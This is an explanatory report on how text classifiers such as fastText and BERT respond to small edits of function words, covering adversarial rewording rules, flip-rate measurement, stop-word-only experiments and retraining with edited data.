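# Why text classifiers rely on unexpected features, and what small changes of function words reveal

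## What does it mean for a text classifier to rely on a word?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one label from a fixed set. Examples include spam filters and systems that sort news stories by topic or reviews into positive and negative. The label sometimes depends on words other than those that carry the subject matter, contrary to what people tend to expect. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives an example from a classifier of film reviews. The model labelled the sentence "Ray Charles is legendary" positive, but changing "is" to "was" made the label negative. The tense is different, but the sentence still contains "legendary", and hardly anyone would read it as a complaint.

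A flip occurs when an edit to a text changes the label the model predicts. To interpret a flip, we need to know how the model gets from a text to a label.

### From a text to a label

Every classifier starts by cutting the text into tokens, the units that it can represent as numbers. In the simplest systems, each token is a word and the model uses only the word counts. *Text Classification* (O'Connor, 2025), a set of university lecture slides, uses the example "i hate the actor i love the movie". The sentence becomes a bag of words, which is a list of counts: two each for "i" and "the", and one each for "hate", "love", "actor" and "movie". The list leaves out word order, so it doesn't show that the hatred was for the actor. Logistic regression, a standard classifier for such counts, has a weight for each word. It multiplies each count by its weight, adds the products and a constant, and turns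 the sum z into the probability that the label is positive, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The decision boundary is at z = 0, where this probability is one half. The model labels a text positive if z is above zero and negative if it is below.

The film-review model was fastText, which is closely related to this. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016) built this quick, simple classifier at Facebook and described it in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*. FastText looks up a vector, a short list of numbers, for each word and, optionally, for each pair of neighbouring words. It averages the vectors and passes the average through a linear layer, which yields one score per label. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Using pairs retains some word order, since "not good" gets its own vector. Joulin and colleagues report that pairs improved performance by 1 to 4 percent.

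The vectors and the extra layer suggest something more intricate than adding up weights. Zolotov and Kung (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, proved that there is nothing more to it. The layer multiplies the average by a matrix B, and multiplying an average by B gives the same result as multiplying each vector by B and averaging afterwards:

B · (1/N) Σ xᵢ = (1/N) Σ (B · xᵢ)

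One can therefore compute B · xᵢ once for every word in the dictionary and discard the layer, leaving one number for each word and label. With two labels, only the difference between a word's two numbers matters, because softmax gives the same probabilities when both scores change by the same amount. So each word needs only one number, and the score of a text is the average of these numbers over its words. Zolotov and Kung left word pairs out of their analysis, but the same algebra applies because each pair is another entry in the look-up table.

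On this account, "Ray Charles is legendary" has seven terms, made up of four words and three adjacent pairs. Replacing "is" changes three of them ("is", "Charles is" and "is legendary"). In such a short sentence, few other terms remain to outweigh the change.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model from Google that works differently. BERT is a transformer, a network in which each token's vector changes from layer to layer under the influence of all the other tokens, on both sides. The tokens are common words and pieces of rarer ones, from a vocabulary of 30,000, and a special marker stands in front of every text. The smaller version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. The developers first pretrain the model on books and English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words in all, mainly by having it fill in tokens hidden at random. To fine-tune it, they add one layer that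 computes a score for each label from the marker's final vector, and they train all the parameters, old and new, on labelled examples. For two labels, the new layer has only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights.

Unlike fastText, BERT has no single number for the effect of "was" on the score. The token has a starting vector, but its effect depends on the words around it, so "was" may lower the score of one review and raise that of another. Measuring the effect requires running the model on the text before and after changing the word and comparing the scores.

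### Function words, content words and stop words

Function words, such as "is" and "was", mainly serve grammar. *Non-Zipfian Distribution of Stopwords or Function Words and Subset Selection Models* (Li and Fontanelli, 2026) counts prepositions ("of", "with"), conjunctions ("and", "but"), pronouns ("he", "me") and auxiliary verbs ("can", "have", "be") as function words. Determiners, which introduce a noun ("the", "a", "this", "that"), are also function words. Content words are the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs that carry the subject matter, such as "legendary". Strictly, "is" is not an auxiliary in the Ray Charles sentence, because it helps no other verb there, but word lists classify words by form rather than by their role in a sentence. A contraction is a shortened form, such as "what's", which combines the function words "what" and "is".

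Stop words are defined by engineers' lists rather than by grammar. Each list contains very common words, which text pipelines often delete before analysis. The lists differ from one another and only partly overlap with the function words. Li and Fontanelli mention a collection of more than 60 lists, ranging from just over 20 words to over 1,000. They took 302 words from the list in spaCy, an open-source language library, and judged that 84 of them were not function words. The spaCy list includes "bottom", "call" and "empty", for example. Another project, Snowball, includes the contraction "what's" in its list, while spaCy's list has no contractions.

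These choices affect which flips can happen. Both lists contain "is" and "was", so a pipeline that deletes stop words would reduce both versions of the Ray Charles sentence to the same three words, and the label could not change. They also contain "not", so the pipeline would turn "not good" into "good".

Function words are also very common. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about 1.1 million words of English, 48 of the 50 most frequent words are on a list of 122 stop words that spaCy shares with NLTK, another language toolkit. Nearly every text contains several function words, so even a small weight on one affects the scores of many texts.

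### One swap, worked through

Suppose a classifier adds up one weight per word and labels a review positive when the sum is above zero. "Is" has a weight of +0.1 and "was" has a weight of −0.3. A lukewarm review that contains "is" once scores +0.3, of which 0.1 comes from "is" and 0.2 from the other words. Replacing "is" with "was" lowers the score by 0.4 to −0.1, which changes the label from positive to negative. Dividing the sum by the number of words, as fastText does, would not change either label.

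An enthusiastic review that starts at +2.0 loses the same 0.4, so it ends at +1.6 and keeps its label. The probability falls from 0.57 to 0.48 for the lukewarm review and from 0.88 to 0.83 for the enthusiastic one. The word lowered both scores equally, but only the lukewarm review was close enough to the decision boundary for its label to change.

A flip rate, the share of texts whose label changes, depends on both how far the swap moves the scores and how close they were to the threshold. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 reviews positive, each containing "is" once, and changing the tense of that word lowers every score by 0.4. If 40 of the reviews scored between 0 and 0.4, those 40 flip, and the flip rate is only 4 percent even though the change affected all 1,000 scores. Now suppose the same change lowers a second classifier's scores by only 0.1, but 100 of its 1,000 reviews scored between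 0 and 0.1. Its flip rate is 10 percent, two and a half times as high, although its scores shifted only a quarter as much. Flip rates therefore rank these two classifiers in the wrong order for how strongly they respond to the word.

The choice of which texts to count matters too. Ribeiro and colleagues also report a figure of 4 percent for replacing "is" with "was", but this is the share of initially correct reviews that the model mislabelled after the change. That base includes reviews without "is", which the replacement could not affect, and excludes reviews that the model had wrong from the start. Counting new mistakes is sensible for debugging a model, but it does not measure the size of the shift.

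Flip rates can also exaggerate a classifier's reliance on a feature. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) studied classifiers that label a document as human- or machine-written. They gave machine-written documents the line breaks and spacing typical of human ones, without changing a word, and measured both the flips and the average change in score. From each result they subtracted the effect of a dummy edit that imposed formatting typical of machine text. On one set of 500 machine-written abstracts, the edit reversed 17.7 percent of the correct decisions made by a detector called RADAR, but the average score over all 500 moved by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. RADAR had correctly identified only 113 of the abstracts before the edit, so the 17.7 percent is about 20 documents. Voznyuk and Grabovoy use the average shift as their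 main measure because the documents that a weak detector gets right are not a random sample.

In a transformer, however, the same swap can raise some scores and lower others, so the mean shift can be near zero even when many individual scores change. The spread of the shifts is therefore worth knowing along with the mean.

### Correlation, reliance and error

"The classifier relies on 'was'" can mean that the word is more common in texts labeled negative, that the word changes the model's score, or that this change causes the model to mislabel texts. People confuse these claims without noticing, and each needs different evidence.

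The correlation between a word and a label can be measured by counting in labelled texts, without a model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high in pairs with "never" as in pairs without it. This does not show that a model trained on MNLI uses the word. Of ten features that correlated with a label in MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava could show that BERT used nine and that RoBERTa, a later transformer of the same family, used six.

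A model relies on a feature if changing that feature, with everything else held fixed, changes the model's output. If the model simply adds up feature weights, we can tell this from the weights. For a transformer, we have to compare its outputs on pairs of texts that differ only in that feature, preferably looking at the scores as well as the predicted labels. The texts don't need correct labels, because the comparison is between two outputs of the same model.

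A feature can correlate very strongly with the label without the classifier relying on it, because the tokenizer, the program that cuts the text into tokens, may remove it. In one collection that Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with 2.0 percent of the machine-written ones. A rule that checks only for a double space is 99 percent accurate there. But the tokenizer of DeBERTa, another transformer, collapses runs of spaces and drops line breaks, so the model never receives the double spaces. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps them. After training on this collection, RoBERTa reached 0.997 and DeBERTa 0.711 on macro-F1, a measure of correct labelling with a maximum of 1. Voznyuk and Grabovoy allow that a larger or better-tuned DeBERTa might have done better, but it still could not have used the double spaces.

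Showing that reliance on a feature causes errors requires correct labels and texts in which the feature and the label no longer go together as they did in training. An ordinary test set is rarely enough because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, developers usually gather test data the same way as training data, so a shortcut that works in one also works in the other. If anything, RoBERTa's use of spaces and line breaks helped it score very well on the collections it was trained on. On four other collections, where human and machine texts had similar formatting, its macro-F1 fell to 0.333, the score for giving every text the same label. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy evened out the formatting before training, the average on those four rose to 0.652. Formatting therefore accounts for a large part of the failure, but not all of it.

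The Ray Charles flip is evidence that the classifier relies on the changed word, because nothing else in the sentence changed. It is also evidence of an error, because the correct label is not in doubt. It is not evidence that "was" correlates with negative reviews in the training set, since the flip could have happened without any real imbalance there. Checking for a correlation would require counting how often "was" occurs in the training set's negative reviews.

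It is unclear how well one of these claims predicts another, and there is little data. For each of ten collections, Voznyuk and Grabovoy measured how easily a simple classifier could tell human from machine texts using only surface features, and how often the formatting edit reversed a public detector's correct decisions. The two measures were strongly correlated (rank correlation 0.94). Surface separability did not predict how much performance detectors trained on one collection lost on other collections (−0.16, indistinguishable from zero with ten data points). The second comparison used different detectors from the first, so a link between reliance and failure on other collections may still appear when the same models are tested for both.

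## Which small changes of function words flip a classifier's prediction?

The Ray Charles flip came from an automatic search for edits of this kind. Ribeiro and colleagues presented the search in July 2018 and ran it on three models: the fastText classifier of film reviews; BiDAF, which answers a question by copying a passage from a given paragraph; and a model that answers questions about a photograph by choosing one of four options. Only the first is strictly a text classifier, but the search works the same way on all three because it only compares a model's output before and after an edit.

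The search targeted oversensitivity, where a model gives different outputs for inputs with nearly the same meaning. With images, one can test for this by adding noise too faint to see. But any change to text is visible, and adding a single word such as "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. The search therefore has to find edits that readers would consider irrelevant, which requires some measure of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

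### How the search works

The measure comes from machine translation. Ribeiro and colleagues trained translation models between English and Portuguese on 2 million sentence pairs, and between English and French on 1 million. The models translate a sentence into both languages and back, and give each possible English result a probability. Good paraphrases get high probabilities, while clumsy sentences get low ones because a translation model also learns which sentences sound natural.

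These probabilities are not comparable from one sentence to the next. In their conference slides, Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with "good movie", which comes back unchanged with probability 0.35, as "good film" with 0.34 and as "great movie" with 0.1. The single word "good" comes back unchanged with probability 0.7 and as "great" with 0.2. Replacing "good" with "great" thus has twice the probability in the second case, only because "good movie" has more close paraphrases among which to divide the total. Dividing by the probability of an unchanged return corrects for this:

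S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

Here x is the original and x′ the paraphrase. "Great" now scores 0.29 in both cases, and "good film" scores 0.97.

Two sentences count as equivalent if S is at least 0.0008. Ribeiro and colleagues set this threshold by having crowdworkers judge candidate paraphrases and choosing the value that best separated the accepted paraphrases from the rejected ones. The threshold is lenient because a paraphrase can be 1,250 times less probable than the unchanged sentence and still pass. If the illustrative figures in the slides were real, "Movie good", which has a probability of 0.001 there, would score about 0.003 and also pass.

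For each sentence that the model gets right, the program generates paraphrases and runs the model on them until the output changes. For example, the model that answers questions about photographs answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" but "green" to "What colour is the tray?" and "Which color is the tray?".

The program then turns single flips into candidate rules. It finds the shortest stretch that differs between the original and the paraphrase, here "What" and "Which", and creates a rule that replaces the first with the second wherever it occurs. It also creates narrower rules that include a neighbouring word ("What color" → "Which color") and more general ones that use part-of-speech tags, which are labels such as "noun" or "verb" that another program assigns to each word. For example, "What NOUN" → "Which NOUN" applies to any question that starts with "what" and a noun.

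A rule is kept only if at least 90 percent of the sentences it produces pass the equivalence test. The rule "What" → "Which" fails because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?", but the version that requires a noun after "What" passes.

Many rules remain, and a person will read only a few. The program therefore picks a small set R that makes the following sum as large as possible:

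Σₓ max over r in R of S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x))

In this formula, r(x) is the sentence after the edit, and SEA is 1 if the edit changes the model's output and passes the equivalence test, and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, each sentence counts only once, however many rules flip it. Suppose all scores are 1, rule A flips 40 reviews, rule B flips 35, including 30 that A also flips, and rule C flips 10 that neither A nor B flips. The program selects A first. It selects C next because C would add 10 reviews and B only 5, although B flips more in total. Selecting rules one at a time may miss the best set, but it always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible sum. Finally, people read the selected rules and reject those that change the meaning.

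### The rules and their flip rates

The table lists rules that Ribeiro and colleagues report for each model. The rate is the share of initially correct validation items that the model got wrong after the edit.

| Task | Replacement | Example and change of output | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | is → was | "It is a really good show to watch": positive to negative | 4% |
| Film reviews | movie → film | "Yeah, the movie pretty much sucked": negative to positive | 2% |
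| Film reviews | film → movie | "Excellent film": positive to negative | 1% |
| Film reviews | this → that | "The camera really likes her in this movie": positive to negative | 1% |
| Film reviews | determiner + noun + is → it is | "The movie is terrible": negative to positive | 1% |
| Questions about a paragraph | What + verb → What's | "What is the NASUWT?": "Trade unions" to "Teachers in Wales" | 2% |
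| Questions about a paragraph | ? → ?? | "How long is the Rhine?": "1,230 km" to "more than 1,050,000" | 3% |
| Questions about a photograph | What + noun → Which + noun | "What color is the jet?": "Gray" to "White" | 3.9% |
| Questions about a photograph | wh-word + verb → contraction | "Who is holding the baby?": "Woman" to "Man" | 3.3% |
| Questions about a photograph | color → colour | "What color is the tray?": "Pink" to "Green" | 2.2% |

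In the published examples, changing "movie" to "film" turns negative labels positive, and the reverse change turns positive labels negative. We would see this pattern if each word had a fixed weight and "film" had a higher weight than "movie". These are content words, but the function-word change from "is" to "was" is also consistent in direction, since the two published examples both change the label from positive to negative.

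The rule "this" → "that" does not fit this pattern. It changed the prediction for the camera sentence to negative, but it changed the prediction for "Now this is a movie I really dislike" to positive. If the classifier only added up one weight per word, the swap would shift every total by the same amount, so all flips would go in one direction.

The likely explanation is that this fastText model also had weights for word pairs. In the sentence about the camera, the swap replaces the pairs "in this" and "this movie" with "in that" and "that movie". In the other sentence, it replaces "Now this" and "this is" with "Now that" and "that is". If the first change lowers the score and the second raises it, the same swap can flip labels in both directions. This is an inference from how fastText computes its score, as Ribeiro and colleagues do not report the weights. A pair is also rarer than either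 of its words, so its weight depends on fewer training examples and more on chance. fastText also stores pairs in a fixed number of slots, 10 million in the experiments by Joulin and colleagues, so two unrelated pairs can share a vector.

The rule that produces "it is" removes a noun, so we cannot attribute the flips it causes to function words alone. For example, "The movie is terrible" loses the word "movie", which may itself have had a negative weight.

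A single flip that did not become one of the reported rules is a clearer example. The model labelled "They are so easy to love, but even more easy to identify with" correctly, but changed its prediction when "They are" became "They're". The two versions differ only in formality, but in fastText the contraction replaces the token "are" and the pairs that contained it with other tokens and pairs.

The rule for "What's" contracts "What has" and "What does" as well as "What is", because its tag matches any third-person singular verb in the present tense. A separate rule that contracts only "is", after any wh-pronoun, caused 70 flips, or 1 percent of the correct answers. A good part of the first rule's 2 percent must therefore come from other verbs. Contracting "What does it mean?" to "What's it mean?" changes the style more than contracting "What is" to "What's". Some of the new answers were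 close to the old ones. For example, "What has been the result of this publicity?" first got the answer "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct", and after the contraction just "teacher misconduct".

The denominator of each rate also includes sentences the edit does not apply to. Nie (2019), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, a blog post from a Stanford reading group, points out that if only 2.2 percent of the questions contained "color", the 2.2 percent rate for "colour" would mean that the British spelling changed the model's prediction on all of them.

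### What the training data lacked

The film-review model was trained on reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, but Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on single-sentence reviews from IMDB to imitate the common practice of training a model on a public dataset and then using it on similar texts from elsewhere. The model mislabelled 22.1 percent of the unedited IMDB reviews. A word or tense that goes with praise on one site may not do so on the other, so the model may have been unusually fragile in this test. Ribeiro and colleagues do not give flip rates for unseen Rotten Tomatoes reviews, so it is unclear how much of the 4 percent flip rate for changing "is" to "was" comes from the change of site.

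The photograph model's training questions all began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How". None began with "Which", so the model had no chance to learn that "Which color" and "What color" mean the same thing. The 3.9 percent for this rule therefore reflects a missing kind of question rather than a misleading pattern in the data. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect a similar cause for "colour", since the questions probably came mostly from Americans.

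These explanations predict different behaviour. If a word has a misleading weight, its flips should mostly go in one direction, as with "is" → "was". If the model has never learned how to treat a word, there is no reason to expect a consistent direction.

### People looking for the same flips

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether crowdworkers could find such rewordings as well as their program could. They took 100 correctly classified reviews and showed each to three workers, who had ten attempts to change the model's label without changing the meaning. At least ten other workers then rated how close each result was to the original. A rewording succeeded if it changed the label and most raters considered it equivalent. The workers succeeded in 25 percent of the 300 trials, and the program's top-scoring paraphrase succeeded in 26 percent. When workers instead chose from the program's five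 best paraphrases, they succeeded in 33 percent.

The workers and the program found different edits. Successful edits by the workers changed 43.3 characters of a review on average, compared with 9.0 for the program. The workers rewrote whole sentences, for example changing "Also great directing and photography" to "Photography and directing were on point". They missed some edits that flip the prediction, such as changing "They are" to "They're".

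The second test involved 26 students, graduates and professors who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing. Nie remarks that linguistics students would have been better experts. The participants could edit validation examples and immediately see the model's output. They could also write replacement rules and see a running count of the mistakes each rule caused. They had about 15 minutes per task and kept up to ten rules. Afterwards they judged 20 rules from the automatic search and accepted those they considered equivalent, but only each person's first ten accepted rules counted in the comparison.

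The experts' own rules flipped 3.3 percent of the correct predictions on reviews and 3.0 percent on questions about photographs, while the automatic rules they accepted flipped 10.9 and 14.2 percent. Judging the automatic rules also took less time than inventing new ones (5.4 minutes versus 12.9 for the reviews). Using both sets together raised the totals only to 12.5 and 15.7 percent, so the automatic rules also caused about half of the flips that the experts found.

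The comparison is uneven because the program had already tried a large number of paraphrases, while the experts had only a quarter of an hour. Both sides also chose their rules on the same validation data used to measure the flip rates, so the rates could be lower on new texts. But neither point explains why people with relevant training, immediate feedback and an instruction to cause as many mistakes as possible caused so few mistakes with their own rules. They could recognise irrelevant edits, accepting on average 17.3 of the 20 automatic rules for reviews as harmless, but they could not guess which ones would change the model's predictions.

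### Do the edits leave the meaning alone?

If "was" and "is" differ in meaning, a classifier may be right to change its prediction when one replaces the other. Linguists have long disagreed about how close in meaning two phrases must be to count as paraphrases. *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) contrasts the logical definition of a paraphrase, which requires exactly the same meaning, with the looser one common in linguistics, which requires approximately the same meaning. It also cites the linguist Clark for the extreme view that any two forms differ in meaning.

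Bhagat and Hovy then asked two people to judge whether different kinds of change produced acceptable paraphrases, using ten sentences for each kind. The judges accepted 95 percent of synonym substitutions, 85 percent of function-word changes and 70 percent of tense changes. These figures are rough because each rests on only 20 judgements, but a change of tense clearly can't be assumed to preserve meaning. One of their examples of a tense paraphrase is "Pat loved Chris" and "Pat loves Chris", and many readers would take the first to mean that the love is over.

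In a film review, the same change usually matters less. "It was a really good show to watch" describes the reviewer's evening, and "It is a really good show to watch" describes the show, but both are praise. The flip is an error because the correct label is the same for both.

An edit can also preserve a passage's meaning but change its correct label, depending on the task. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier that separates modern from early modern English. For this task, replacing "why" with "wherefore" can change the correct label.

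Rules found on one task can work poorly on another. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues took rules that Ribeiro and colleagues had found on film reviews and applied them to short factual claims, which a system must support or refute with evidence from Wikipedia. In a sample of about 100 edited claims that they inspected, only 50 percent were still grammatical and correctly labelled, compared with 97 percent of unedited claims. New rules generated with the same method from a fact-checking model did only slightly better, at 62.5 percent with the full development set and 55 percent with a tenth of it.

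Many of the failures involved function words. The rules often replaced "a" with "the", changed other determiners and quantifiers, or deleted "only". A film review usually keeps its verdict after such changes, but a factual claim may become false or meaningless. Replacing "movie" with "film" worked well on the claims, so in this case the rules for content words transferred better than those for function words.

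Swapping "this" for "that" raises a subtler problem, because "this" carries some emotion. Language Log's 2008 post *Affective demonstratives for everyone* reports counts from over 110,000 Amazon and Tripadvisor reviews. "This" followed by a noun was most common in one-star and five-star reviews, with no clear lean towards praise or complaint. Potts and Schwarz (2010), in *Affective 'this'*, build on the linguist Robin Lakoff's older proposal that speakers use "this" to draw the listener into a shared feeling, as in "This Henry Kissinger is really something!". They argue that the effect is a matter of degree and occurs in many contexts.

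Replacing "this" with "that" may well make a review sound less emotional. But if "this" strengthens both praise and complaint, replacing it is no reason to change the predicted sentiment. If a classifier treated "this" as a sign of strong feeling, the replacement should move both enthusiastic and angry reviews closer to the decision boundary without taking them across it. On this account, the model's flips from negative to positive and from positive to negative are still errors, at least where the rest of the sentence makes the verdict clear.

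Researchers also disagree about how to ask people whether an edit preserves meaning. Morris and colleagues object that many studies ask raters how "similar" two sentences are, and that raters may call sentences similar just because they differ by a few words. This objection partly applies to the 2018 experiments, in which crowdworkers rated similarity from 1 to 5, but 5 was labeled "exactly the same meaning", and an edit counted only if its median rating was at least 4.

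Morris and colleagues examined two later programs that flip labels by replacing words with supposed synonyms. They asked people to rate whether the edits preserved the meaning, on a scale where 4 means "agree". The edits averaged 3.28 for one program and 2.70 for the other. When Morris and colleagues tightened the first program's checks on meaning and grammar to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80 percent to under 20 percent, which suggests that most of the apparent fragility had come from bad paraphrases.

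That collapse does not directly apply to the 2018 rules, because the programs differ. The synonym programs may replace several words in a sentence until the label changes, and one of their edits turned "romantic ride" into "sappy motorbike". A rule such as "is" → "was" makes one fixed replacement, which a person can check on many sentences before accepting it. The experts accepted only 8.7 of the 20 rules for questions about photographs. One rejected rule, "on" → "in", changes "What is on?" into "What is in?", which asks about something else, so a classifier should not ignore the change. Another replaces "are" with "is" and produces "Where is the water bottles?". Ribeiro and colleagues attribute such failures to their translation-based score, which penalises changes of preposition too little and favours common words.

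For film reviews, the strongest evidence that the accepted edits are harmless is this direct check by people who could see the rule and the sentences it changed. The check is better evidence that the edits preserve the label than that they preserve the meaning, but the flip rates depend on the label.

### Retraining, and the limits of a rule list

These rules can also be used to try to repair the model. Ribeiro and colleagues took the 16 rules for film reviews that at least 20 of the 26 experts had accepted and applied them to the training reviews. They added the edited copies to the training set with their original labels, then retrained the model.

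The copies weaken the link between a word and a label. Suppose "was" occurs in 200 negative and 100 positive training reviews, while "is" occurs in 200 of each and never in the same review as "was". Adding copies of those 400 reviews with "is" replaced by "was" brings the counts for "was" to 400 negative and 300 positive. Among reviews with "was", negative ones go from twice as common as positive ones to a third more common. This smaller imbalance should lead training to give "was" a weaker negative weight.

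To measure the effect, Ribeiro and colleagues applied the same rules to validation reviews that the model had classified correctly. Retraining reduced the error rate on these edited reviews from 12.6 to 3.4 percent. On the ordinary validation reviews, the error rate went from 22.1 to 21.3 percent, a change no larger than retraining from a different random starting point would produce. For questions about photographs, four rules were enough to reduce the error rate on edited items from 12.6 to 1.4 percent. The ordinary error rate went from 44.4 to 45.7 percent, again within the range of chance.

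The model could therefore lose these word preferences with no measurable drop in accuracy. But the test used the same rules that had produced the extra training data, so we can't tell whether the retrained model had become less sensitive to rewording in general or only to the 16 replacements it had now seen. Testing it on accepted rules left out of the retraining, or running the whole search again on the new model, would have shown which.

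The rules also may not work on other models, because the search selects them for flipping one particular model's predictions. When Thorne and colleagues applied the film-review rules to claims for six fact-checking systems, the average error was 47.4 percent, compared with 44.8 percent on unedited claims, even though half of the edited claims were faulty. This is a poor test of transfer between models because the task also changed, but it doesn't support the idea that a replacement that flips one model's predictions will flip those of others.

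The 2018 rates also can't be applied to transformers such as BERT, in which the effect of "was" depends on the words around it. Small edits can still flip these models' predictions. Even with their strict checks in place, Morris and colleagues found that a BERT model trained on Rotten Tomatoes changed its label for "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" from negative to positive when "film" became "films". Models from 2025 and 2026 would need to be tested to find out how often such edits change their predictions.

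## How much can a classifier predict from function words alone?

A flipped prediction shows that one model responds to one word, but not how much a text's function words together reveal about its label. *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks* (Liusie, Raina and colleagues, 2022) measured this by reducing each text to its stop words, shuffling them and training BERT to predict the label from them. "The camera really likes her in this movie" might become "this the in her".

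Liusie and colleagues did this for six collections. IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and SST contain film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. The Twitter collection contains tweets labelled by emotion, which the researchers grouped into positive and negative. In BoolQ, the model reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it. Both labels are equally common in every collection, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. The table shows accuracy in percent.

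| Collection | BERT, full text | BERT, shuffled stop words | Counting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 97.6 | 77.3 | 70.4 |
| IMDB | 94.2 | 68.7 | 64.3 |
| BoolQ | 66.9 | 63.1 | 57.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 85.2 | 60.5 | 60.4 |
| SST | 92.4 | 60.3 | 62.4 |
| Twitter | 98.4 | 57.8 | 58.2 |

All the stop-word results are above chance, but they vary a lot. On BoolQ, BERT's two scores are unusually close, at 13.1 points above chance with stop words alone and 16.9 with the full text. This is mostly because BERT does poorly on the full text. The two models may be right about different questions, so the small gap doesn't show that the full-text model gets most of its answers from stop words.

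Text length probably explains part of the variation. Yelp and IMDB reviews often run to several sentences or paragraphs, whereas the Rotten Tomatoes and SST texts are single sentences and tweets are short. Longer texts contain more stop words, and weak evidence from each word adds up. Suppose each stop word in a text points to the correct label with probability 0.52, independently of the others, and we choose the label that most of them point to. With 10 stop words, we would be right about 55 percent of the time, and with 100 about 66 percent. Real words are not independent, so the gain would be smaller. Yelp also had by far the most training texts, 448,000 compared with 20,000 for IMDB and 6,920 for SST, so length can't explain all of the variation.

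### A score made from counts

The last column of the table comes from a much simpler method. Liusie and colleagues counted how often each stop word occurs in the positive and in the negative training texts. P(w) is the share of word w among all stop words in the positive texts, and Q(w) is its share in the negative ones. The score of a text is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable its stop words are under the two sets of shares:

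score = log [P(w₁) · P(w₂) · … / (Q(w₁) · Q(w₂) · …)]

A text with a score above zero gets the positive label.

Suppose the list has only three words, with these made-up shares:

| Word | Share in positive texts (P) | Share in negative texts (Q) | log(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.22 |
| is | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.18 |
| was | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.56 |

The review "The plot was clever and the cast was superb" then reduces to "was", "and", "was". Its score is −0.56 + 0.22 − 0.56 = −0.90, so it gets the negative label despite "clever" and "superb". If the reviewer had written "is" both times, the score would have been 0.18 + 0.22 + 0.18 = +0.58 and the label positive.

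Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so this classifier also has one fixed weight per word, like those at the start of the report. The weights come directly from counting.

On the three collections of short texts, this score does about as well as BERT or slightly better, so the signal there seems to consist of differences in word frequency. On Yelp, IMDB and BoolQ, BERT is 4 to 7 points ahead. It may have learned that certain stop words matter in combination, and it may also have used the number of stop words, which shuffling preserves and which indicates how long the original text was. Liusie and colleagues did not separate these possibilities.

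### Negation is on the list

Liusie and colleagues argue that, from a human perspective, a shuffled set of stop words should have no causal relationship with the label. Whether that is right depends on which words are on the list, and they used a copy of NLTK's. Li and Fontanelli give 122 words that the NLTK and spaCy lists share, including "no", "nor", "not", "too", "very", "few", "against" and "but". Unless the copy omitted "no" and "not", BERT received every occurrence of both words in the reviews.

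A person who sees "not", "too", "no" and "very" in random order can't tell what the review is about, but could reasonably guess that it is a complaint. Some of the 77.3 percent on Yelp may therefore come from words that do bear on sentiment. Liusie and colleagues do not report a run without the negations and intensifiers, so we don't know how much. The experiment shows that the words on a standard stop list predict the label, so deleting them loses information. The experiment is weaker evidence that words with no bearing on sentiment can predict it.

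Small words can also matter in ways readers would not expect. Riloff warned in *Little Words Can Make a Big Difference for Text Classification* (1995) that stop lists discard useful evidence. One of her tasks was to pick out reports of terrorist attacks in Latin America from 1,500 news texts, about half of which were relevant. Of all occurrences of "casualties", 46.1 percent were in relevant texts, compared with 84.7 percent for "no casualties". Reports of military fighting also mention casualties, while "no casualties" was more typical of reports about attacks on civilians. The passive "was bombed by" was a better sign of a relevant text than the active "bombed" (77.8 versus 54.1 percent).

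In a second collection, about joint business ventures, 82.8 percent of the texts containing "venture" were relevant. Every text in which "between" followed "venture" was relevant, because "between" usually means that the article goes on to name the partners. Phrases such as "venture capitalists" and "joint venture legislation" don't need "between".

These figures are correlations within her collections, and some of the phrases were rare. But they concern function words in context, and shuffling destroys that context. In a shuffled list, "no" could have modified "casualties" or any other noun. A model that reads whole sentences can therefore get more information from function words than the shuffled experiments suggest.

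### Models trained on complete reviews

In the experiments so far, BERT was trained only on stop words. A model trained on full reviews, which also contain words like "superb" and "awful", might ignore stop words. To test this, Liusie and colleagues trained two models on complete IMDB reviews, then tested them on texts reduced to shuffled stop words. One was ordinary BERT, which is pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and the other was the same kind of network started from random values without that pretraining. The test texts came from IMDB, from Rotten Tomatoes as a related source, and from Twitter as out-of-domain data, meaning texts of a different kind from those in training.

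| Model | Test input | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Full text | 94.2 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| BERT | Shuffled stop words | 57.7 | 53.7 | 50.0 |
| Without pretraining | Full text | 88.2 | 73.7 | 59.1 |
| Without pretraining | Shuffled stop words | 60.0 | 57.3 | 50.5 |

On IMDB, both models did better than chance with stop words alone, although neither had trained on such input. They must have learned some association between these words and the labels from the complete reviews. The model without pretraining was worse at classifying complete reviews but slightly better with stop words alone. The difference was larger with Yelp as the training collection, where BERT scored 56.6 percent on shuffled stop words and the other model scored 65.0 percent.

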